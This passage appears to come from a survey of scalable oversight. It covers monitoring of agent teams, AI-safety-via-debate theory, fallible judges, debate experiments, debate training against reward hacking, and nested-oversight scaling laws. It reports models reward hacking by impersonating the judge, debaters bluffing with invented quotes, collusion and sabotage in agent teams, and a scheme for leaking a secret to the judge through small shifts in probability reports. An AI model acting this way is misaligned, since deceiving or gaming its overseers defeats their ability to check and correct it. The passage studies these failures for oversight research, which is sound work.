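One feature of Codex avoids some of this because the lead doesn't write the summary. For batches of similar tasks, a user can supply a table with one row per item, and Codex starts a worker for each row. Each worker must submit its result exactly once in a fixed format. If a worker exits without reporting, the exported table shows an error in that row. An overseer with 30 files would see at once that 12 had no result. A worker could still submit a false result, but it couldn't skip an item unnoticed,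 and the overseer would know which worker to check.

The same idea can work in a free-form report. A developer could require every subagent to list the files it read, and have a program compare that list with the log of files the subagent actually opened. The comparison requires no judgment and takes very little time, even for a thousand transcripts. It only works while the logs exist, though. Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default, so someone who discovers an error two months later may have only the summary.

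Reading transcripts one at a time may also miss harm that is split between agents, because each agent's transcript can look harmless on its own. Ought had a similar worry about computations in which each step looks sensible but nobody sees the whole. In its 2026 experiments with groups of Claude agents, Anthropic found collusion and sabotage as well as ordinary coordination failures. A monitor would need to follow the messages and shared notes that connect the agents, and a team of 1,000 with a common database has far more of these connections than a lead agent with six separate helpers.

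## Debate when the judge can check only a few steps

No person can read the transcripts of a thousand agents, so debate relies on an opponent to choose which parts a person reads. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Developers train each system to win, which rewards it for finding the weakest step in the other's argument and showing it to the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), assuming that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Later theorems show that the judge needs to read very little, provided that the opponent can find the mistake.

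### One path through the tree

In the simplest version, both systems state an answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Papers on debate usually call the systems Alice and Bob. In one example from Irving and colleagues, asked where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

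A question tree for the same problem would cover the beaches, the weather, the prices and every other destination, but the debate follows a single branch. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she is no longer defending Alaska against Bali. A full tree of width 10 and depth 4 has 10,000 leaves, while a debate takes four steps and ends at one of them. The judge can treat that leaf as evidence about the other 9,999 only because an opponent who wanted to win chose it.

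The limit on statements can decide the outcome. If the vacation debate stops after two statements, Bali looks better. After three it is Alaska, and after four it is Bali again. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. A fixed number of rounds may cut it off earlier. (The next section covers what happened in experiments with such limits.)

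Counting primes shows how following one path works. Suppose Alice claims that 82,026 of the numbers below 2^20 are prime, when the right count is 82,025. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so if her two figures add up to 82,026, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After 20 rounds, a single number remains. The judge has done 20 additions and needs to test only that number for primality, instead of about a million. This method helps with claims like the earlier one that a number has no divisors, but it works only if Bob knows which half is wrong.

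In theory, the number of rounds limits a debate much as depth limits a question tree. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. With a fixed number of rounds, it can decide fewer problems, though still more than a question tree of fixed depth, which can decide only problems in P. One statement from Alice is enough for any problem whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Alice can always find such a proof when one exists.

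### Twenty-three bits from a million gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no problem through debate. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns for a number of rounds fixed before anyone sees the input. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each bit based on those already read. The problem's *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits the judge can read while the honest debater can still guarantee the right verdict, whatever the other debater does. It doesn't include the amount of work the debaters do.

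Their most useful protocol is a form of *cross-examination*. Take a computation made of 2^20 gates, each combining two bits by a simple rule such as AND. Alice argues that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then the gate's value and its two inputs. That makes 23 bits, from a transcript of more than a million. If Bob names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice gave its output as 1, she loses. If the gate is correct, Bob loses. (Bob also wins if he points out that Alice wrote 1 for the final output, contradicting her own claim.)

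A false claim must contain such a gate. The inputs to the circuit are correct and the final output is wrong, so somewhere in between there is a first wrong value, computed from right ones. In general, the judge reads at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits, so doubling the size of the computation adds just one bit.

The two sides can also walk down through the circuit, as in the prime-counting debate. They take turns pointing to the input that supports their case until they reach a single bit of the original data. The number of bits the judge reads is at most the circuit's depth plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination. The transcript is much shorter than in cross-examination because Alice doesn't have to write out a million values, but the judge has to read all of it.

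Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main result is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, for an input of *n* bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus an advice string of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not its content. To prove one direction, they start with an ordinary debate that a judge could decide in polynomial time. Alice then writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to one mistake in it. The judge only has to check that step instead of reading the whole debate.

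No protocol can do much better on most problems. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on what came before, can reach at most 2^*ℓ* different positions across all possible outcomes. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three bits. The figure of 20 is closer to a minimum, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that about 20 queries would be enough for a million-bit input however complex the problem. Their formula gives 63 queries for that input if judging the original debate takes *n*³ steps.

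63 bits is still very little to read. But the theorem assumes a judge who checks single logic gates and never makes a mistake. In a debate in ordinary language, the disputed step might be whether a clinical trial was properly randomized, which is harder to judge than to read. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for the circuit of a million gates, because Bob can find the wrong gate by repeating the calculation, but for PSPACE problems in general, that could take longer than the age of the universe.

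### A flaw that nobody can find

Between the 2018 proposal and these theorems, researchers tried debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics problems. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what went wrong. They could fix several problems by changing the rules. For example, they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch, because a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could understand. Debaters also made vague statements and later interpreted them however suited their case. The remedy was to question a saved copy of the debater, which has no information about which branch the debate has since followed and so can't adjust its answer. This is another use of separate contexts, and it too is called cross-examination.

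Researchers identified a problem with debate that they could not fix, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Each step is hard to assess, so neither debater knows which one is false, and the judge has time to check only one. Bob knows the argument has a flaw because its conclusion is false, but he can only guess where, with a 1% chance of picking the false step. If the judge checked steps at random, it would take 95 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If 20 of the steps were false, 13 checks would be enough for the same chance of finding at least one.

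To a judge who can check only a few steps, a sound argument looks nearly identical to a flawed one of the same length. In both cases, one debater says that all the steps are probably right, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere but admits to not knowing where. The steps the judge checks are always correct if the argument is sound and correct 99% of the time if it is flawed.

Arguments like this are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. She then defends each in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After seven levels there are 128 statements, and exactly one is false. Greater depth helps the dishonest side here, since each extra level halves the chance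 that a random check finds the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano also give a cryptographic example based on RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite but whose factors nobody had published. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than proving that they exist. They worry more about their physics examples, where the honest arguments were long and fragile too. One honest argument tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it filled in, and at some leaves the judge had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest answer.

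Researchers studying debate concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They expected the same limit to apply to systems trained to imitate question trees. That seems right, because a tree can also depend on subquestions that the model can't answer reliably, and an overseer who samples a few nodes will usually find nothing wrong.

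### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to allow only arguments whose every step the debaters can judge for themselves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater to write out its reasoning in full, in steps that a person could check. The other debater reads all of it and points to a bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. The debate is *doubly efficient* because the judge does little work and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even to beat an opponent with unlimited computation.

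To meet this requirement, Alice would have to expand each of her 100 hard steps until a person could judge every line directly. If that took 1,000 lines per step, Bob would check 100,000 lines and the judge would check one. Alice could no longer rely on a claim that nobody can settle, because the requirement wouldn't allow it as a line.

The protocol limits debate to arguments short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. An experienced physicist may see at once that an answer is wrong but need a book to explain why to a layperson. The protocol also assumes that both debaters can predict how people would judge any step. After training, no human takes part, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

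People also disagree, so the 2023 paper includes a version of debate for uncertain judgments. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one for a clear flaw in its method. She must estimate what share of people would agree that the study has that flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

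The number of human ratings needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much small changes in human answers can affect the result. If every answer became one percentage point more or less likely, the final result could shift by up to *K* points. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument itself, so the paper calls it constant when *K* is constant. With the constants in the published protocol, though, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter proof could reduce this a lot, but the protocol has to detect differences of about a sixth of a percentage point, which no small panel can do. In a 100-step argument where every step must hold, *K* is about 100 and *K*² is about 10,000, so people would do better to check all 100 steps.

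### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to keep the short path through the tree without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

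In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. Alice's trick no longer works, because she now has to find the mistake in Bob's numbers. Like Bob, she doesn't know which step is false, so she can't name one where 99% is clearly wrong.

However, an honest Alice with a sound 100-step argument is in nearly the same position. She can say that a step deserves 100%, but a difference of one percentage point isn't enough to win. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly change the main claim's probability. A chain of 100 necessary steps fails this test. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be that step, the conclusion is certainly false even though every step is 99% likely to be true.

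Alice needs only one stable way to make her case, and if one way is unstable, she may be able to find another. The paper gives the example of Alice as a programmer defending a large software change. Bob can't find a bug just by reading the code, but he can ask for tests. If Alice supplies enough of them, the code is very likely to work even if Bob doubts each individual test.

The protocol needs a stable argument only to accept a true claim. If Alice is lying, Bob can win on average whether or not her argument is stable, using about as much computation as she does. The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could make the system useless for many questions. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and the physics problems suggest that some don't, at least in a form that laypeople can follow.

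The guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions, so some false claims may get through. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so the proof has to fix her strategy first and then construct his by playing her against herself. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

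### A cost that depends on the question

In October 2026, those three and a fourth colleague published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes or pick a subclaim at random, in which case the debate continues with that subclaim. After a set number of levels, a person judges the current subclaim.

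Suppose Alice's claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. She says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one she is wrong about. But if Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error is enough to overturn her conclusion, so Bob's chance of finding one may be as low as one in 50.

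The paper measures this with the *fractional block sensitivity*, *ρ*. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if reversed has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is *ρ*. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of those sets, so he picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*. After *d* levels, the chance of catching her is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

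The table applies this to trees in which every claim rests on 99 subclaims.

| What Alice claims at every level | *ρ* | Chance of catching a lie, depth 1 | Chance, depth 3 | Runs for a 95% chance, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed and all 99 are true | 2.0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| A majority is needed and 66 are true | 3.9 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 59 | 174 |
| A majority is needed and 50 are true | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
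| All 99 are needed and all are true | 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,000 | 2.9 million |

All four trees have 970,299 leaves and the same depth. Twenty-two checks give good protection against a lie if the evidence is overwhelming, but if every subclaim is needed, random sampling is worse than checking every leaf once. A depth limit alone is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a question needs.

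The amount of computation this protocol needs depends on the question, but someone must still choose the depth and the largest acceptable *ρ* before the debate starts. If they set *ρ* too low, an honest Alice loses on questions where the best argument is more sensitive than *ρ* allows. If they set it high enough for the most fragile questions, they must plan for far more runs. They could use a different setting for each question, but they would need to know roughly how fragile the evidence is in advance.

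The guarantees don't vary, and they hold for each question separately instead of on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Alice can't save effort by making a fragile argument look robust, because Bob calculates *ρ* from the structure of her argument and her answers so far. In the agent teams described earlier, an overseer had no comparable way to check whether a lead agent had done enough work. But everyone must accept in advance the rule that links subclaims to conclusions, and a majority of published papers can be wrong.

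Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. In the 100-step argument, Bob and the judge must examine at least 90 steps between them to reach the right verdict 95% of the time. If Bob can judge the steps himself, he can examine nearly all of them and show the judge just one, as in doubly-efficient debate. If he can't, the judge must examine at least 90 steps, whatever the protocol's rules.

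### Judges who make mistakes

Most of these protocols treat a person's judgment of a single step as correct by definition. This assumption is generous, because people in Ought's trials who saw one step at a time disagreed widely. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption for one person and one AI system, with no opponent. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough checks have passed.

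Suppose that a check, when done properly, passes a false claim with a probability of at most *q*, and that the person does it properly with a probability of at least *c*. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

and the chance that it passes several checks is at most the product of these numbers. A true claim has to survive every check too. If the AI system gives an adequate answer with a probability of at least *a*, the claim survives *n* checks with a probability of at least (*ac*)^*n*. More checks therefore make it harder for a false claim to get through but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

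In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 20%, the system always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check because of fatigue. The reviewer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
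| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | Under 0.00001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | Under 0.00001% | 22.0% |

Any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets. After the first few checks, more checks add almost no benefit but keep raising the risk of rejecting a true claim.

Each of these checks catches at least 80% of false claims when done properly. But in the 100-step argument with one flaw, a random check has only a 1% chance of catching the flaw. A person who is 98.5% reliable would need 303 checks to bring the chance of accepting the false argument below 5%. After that many checks, the guaranteed chance that a sound argument survives is only about 1%. Human error therefore makes the problem of obfuscated arguments considerably worse, and more checks don't fix it. A rule that allowed a second look after a failed check would reject fewer sound arguments, but it would need its own analysis.

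Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a person has to verify the product of two matrices with a fixed amount of effort. Redoing the multiplication is an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of wrong products could pass. The person could instead run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Together, these tests let through at most 3.3% of wrong products and accept at least 91.1% of right ones. That meets the targets of passing at most 5% of wrong products and accepting at least 90% of right ones, while the single check misses the first target. This result depends on the assumed reliability figures. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets and reject fewer correct products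 than the five tests.

The figure for *c* must also hold when the AI system is trying to cause mistakes. A system could word a false answer so that a tired reader misses the problem, and measuring reliability on honest answers wouldn't reveal this. The theory takes *c* as given, and the paper's simulations used a second AI model in place of the person, so neither shows a realistic value.

### True statements that still steer the judge

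An opponent does help with one problem from the section on separate contexts, where a model recommended a used car without asking about flood damage. In a debate about whether to buy the car, Bob wins by mentioning the flood damage.

He has no such reason to correct a misleading impression that doesn't affect the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. Suppose the bridge has ten serious faults, three due to poor maintenance, and any one would prove her case. If she presents only those three, everything she says is true and she deserves to win, but a judge who has seen nothing else may blame the maintenance crew. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater challenge a misleading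 implication, but only by arguing about which answer to the question is better, and here Alice has the better answer.

Holland and colleagues proved a version of this for the 2023 protocol with uncertain judgments. Alice reports a probability at each step, and Bob can object only if it is off by more than some tolerance. She can therefore shift every report slightly up or down, depending on a secret she wants to convey. No single shift is large enough for Bob to challenge, and the shifts barely change her chance of winning. But the information about the secret in the judge's transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed fraction of the secret's total information.

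With *K* = 1, the largest shift that the theorem shows won't hurt Alice's chances is 1/2,400. At that size, leaking a substantial part of the secret would take on the order of six million rounds, so this channel matters only in enormous debates. The theorem measures what a judge could in principle learn from the transcript. It doesn't measure changes in belief, such as those a debater could cause in a few sentences by choosing among true pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example.

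Their partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as single ones. Random errors mostly cancel out over many rounds, but a consistent shift doesn't, so averaging over 100 rounds reveals shifts about a tenth as large. Under this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her reports by more than the new threshold wins less than 1% of the time. The judge now has to examine a whole window of rounds to settle one challenge, which undoes part of the reduction in work that made debate attractive. The remedy also applies only to numerical reports. In the bridge example, Bob would have to show that Alice's choice of faults was slanted, and the judge would have to look at the seven faults she left out.

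## Debate experiments with a fixed number of rounds

The theorems about debate assume a judge who checks each disputed step correctly. Researchers who test debate with real judges must also set its length, typically three rounds with about 150 words per speech. The debaters are usually two copies of a strong model, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the whole transcript.

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on fallible judges that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as this judge. Most experiments make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. This is harsher than real use, where a good model is wrong less than half the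 time. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

### Early experiments on rounds and speech length

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy. Skilled human debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each speech had at most 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotes that the software had checked against the story. Consultants got twice as much space. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies.

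The number of rounds wasn't fixed. The judge decided when to stop and was scored by

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

Each round of debate raised the first term by 0.09 on average, more than the penalty for a round, while each round of consultancy raised it by only 0.01. Judges still used more rounds in consultancies (4.0 on average, compared with 2.7 in debates). In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues blame early stopping for many of these errors. That is plausible, but they don't report how often judges stopped after one round and were right.

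*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but had GPT-4-Turbo debate for a fixed three rounds. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. A further test, using only AI judges, varied the number of rounds from one to six. More rounds didn't make debates more accurate, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round. Accuracy in consultancies did rise with more rounds, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less willing to go along with the consultant.

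Khan and colleagues also varied the length of speeches. Debaters told to write 200 or 300 words beat those told to write 100, because the AI judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. People may be less sensitive to length. One of the human trials with GPT-4 debaters compared speeches of about 100 words with speeches of over 300, and accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the human trials with these debaters.

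*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Cutting the number of turns from three to one had no significant effect. Debate beat consultancy, but on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

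Only Khan and colleagues varied both the number of rounds and the length of speeches. Kenton and colleagues tested two different numbers of turns, and Michael and colleagues let the judge choose the number. The models used in all of these experiments are now old, which matters because a weak debater may not be able to make good use of a second round.

### One critique does most of the work

Newer models give much the same result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids. A *proposer* wrote a solution and a *critic* agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, so the study compared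 debate with open consultancy.

The researchers also ran versions without the later speeches, in which the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's opening message. The scores below are differences in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions and for recognizing incorrect ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from full debate over consultancy | Gain from one critique over the solution alone |
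|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | +0.177 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | +0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 | −0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | +0.023 |

The gains in the first three rows are clear, but those in the last two could be due to chance. Where debate helped, the later speeches added nothing measurable. With the first pair of models, the judge scored 0.661 on the solution alone, 0.692 after the proposer had defended it, 0.846 after one critique and 0.833 after a full debate. For the three pairs that benefited, the short and full debates led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A fixed budget of one answer, one critique and one verdict would therefore have done as well with fewer calls.

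Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution made no clear difference for one pair of Qwen models and lowered the other pair's score by 0.056. The judge needed a model that looked for mistakes, and the second consultant only argued for its own solution.

Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. An overseer who saw only the verdicts would miss this change. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule,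 but developers can test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

The gain from debate also depended on the judge. It fell from 0.140 to 0.033 when the larger Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, because the larger model could already find most of the mistakes alone. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also reduced the gain, to 0.073.

### Training models to win debates

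Those debaters had not been trained to debate, and a second or third turn might help more if they had been. The original proposal was to use debate for training, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where one model's verdicts serve as another's reward. *Reward hacking* here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

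One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticizes it. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. The true answers served only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

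| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge sees Alice's solution | 72.6 |
| Judge sees her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of only two percentage points. Its effect later in training matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

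Accuracy under debate leveled off about 40% of the way through training. The researchers also matched versions of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other, and found no consistent improvement after that point. They don't know why accuracy stayed below the 77.3% that true answers made possible. In a separate test, they gave Bob true answers as his training signal. He learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so the judge may have been the limiting factor.

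Bob became less honest during training. His instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early on he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because his reward came from votes against Alice. He learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. An objection from a fully trained Bob is therefore weak evidence of an error, and the judge has to check it.

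### Word limits and the extra rebuttal

Even these results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. The researchers think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They set limits of 50, 100 and 150 words in different runs and penalized critiques that went over. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, though at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The limits also have a drawback, since a subtle mathematical error may take more than 150 words to explain.

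Kenton and colleagues also tried a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob. It brought no advantage with the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, three turns worked better than two, and two better than one. After three turns, its accuracy nearly matched the standard judge's after two.

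This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches made no difference with any judge. Training may explain the difference. In front of the weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotes from Alice's solution and claiming she had misread the problem, which gave Alice something to correct. She also learned to reply in capital letters and accuse Bob of misconduct. The extra turn improved the judge's verdicts without making the debate more honest.

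### More evidence or more persuasion

Another round can change a verdict by adding new evidence, such as a quote the judge hasn't seen, or by giving both sides another chance to persuade the judge with evidence already presented. If accuracy stays flat as rounds increase, either both effects are small or they cancel out, and none of these experiments shows which.

Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring what more rounds of debate add. They gave an AI judge the debaters' quotes alone, their arguments without checked quotes, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. But the researchers didn't vary the number of rounds, so their results don't show the effect of a fourth.

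They inferred from the flat accuracy that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But when they had a model rate drafts of each speech for persuasiveness, its ratings for the wrong side fell with each round, while those for the right side rose.

Later rounds may also have contained little new evidence. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often repeated quotes from earlier rounds. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Extra rounds between those models may therefore have tested persuasion more than evidence. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, judges could see the whole problem from the start, so a critic could only tell them where to look, and one message was usually enough for that.

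To separate the effects of persuasion and evidence, researchers could run debates of two, four and six rounds with the same quotes available, then fix the number of rounds and vary the number of new quotes. If accuracy fell with more rounds but rose with more new quotes, persuasion would be lowering accuracy and evidence raising it. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with trained debaters, since the runs without word limits suggest that training can greatly increase the effect of persuasion.

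### How many levels of overseers

A different limit applies when the judge is too weak. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each step is easier if the gap between the two models is small, but every step has to succeed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated the best number of steps using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10-to-1 odds of winning.

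In the simplest version of their model, an extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and evading oversight. Let *G* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, *n* the number of steps, and *A* the advantage that an overseer has over a system of equal ability. The chance that all the steps succeed is

1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^*n*.

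The table applies this formula with *A* = 400, which favors the overseer.

| Gap in general ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% | 37% | 2 |
| 800 | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% | 4 |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 11% | 8 |

As the gap grows, the best number of steps increases, but the chance of success falls even with that number. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability (*A* = 0), extra steps only lower the chance of success. With a gap of 400, for example, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

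Engels and colleagues then used 14 models from early 2025 or before to estimate these quantities for four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding flaws that another model had hidden in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. They predict the following success rates for a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps.

| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
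| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks best partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In debate, Mafia and the escape game, more steps become worthwhile as the gap grows, because overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. In the code game, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one is best for large gaps. Stronger models succeeded more often at planting flaws in the code game mainly because their altered code worked more often, and their working flaws were no harder to detect.

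These success rates are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and never used a model that had passed one check to oversee the next. The debates had three rounds, and a judge won by picking the right answer to one question, which is much easier than establishing that a model can be trusted to oversee others. The researchers also acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, so errors could build up or shrink along the chain.

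## Reasoning models with adjustable thinking budgets

The systems described so far all divide the work among several people or model calls. A *reasoning model* can answer a hard question in a single call by first writing a long chain of thought. Such a call has a depth of 0 and a call count of 1, and the limit that matters is the *thinking budget*, the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning.

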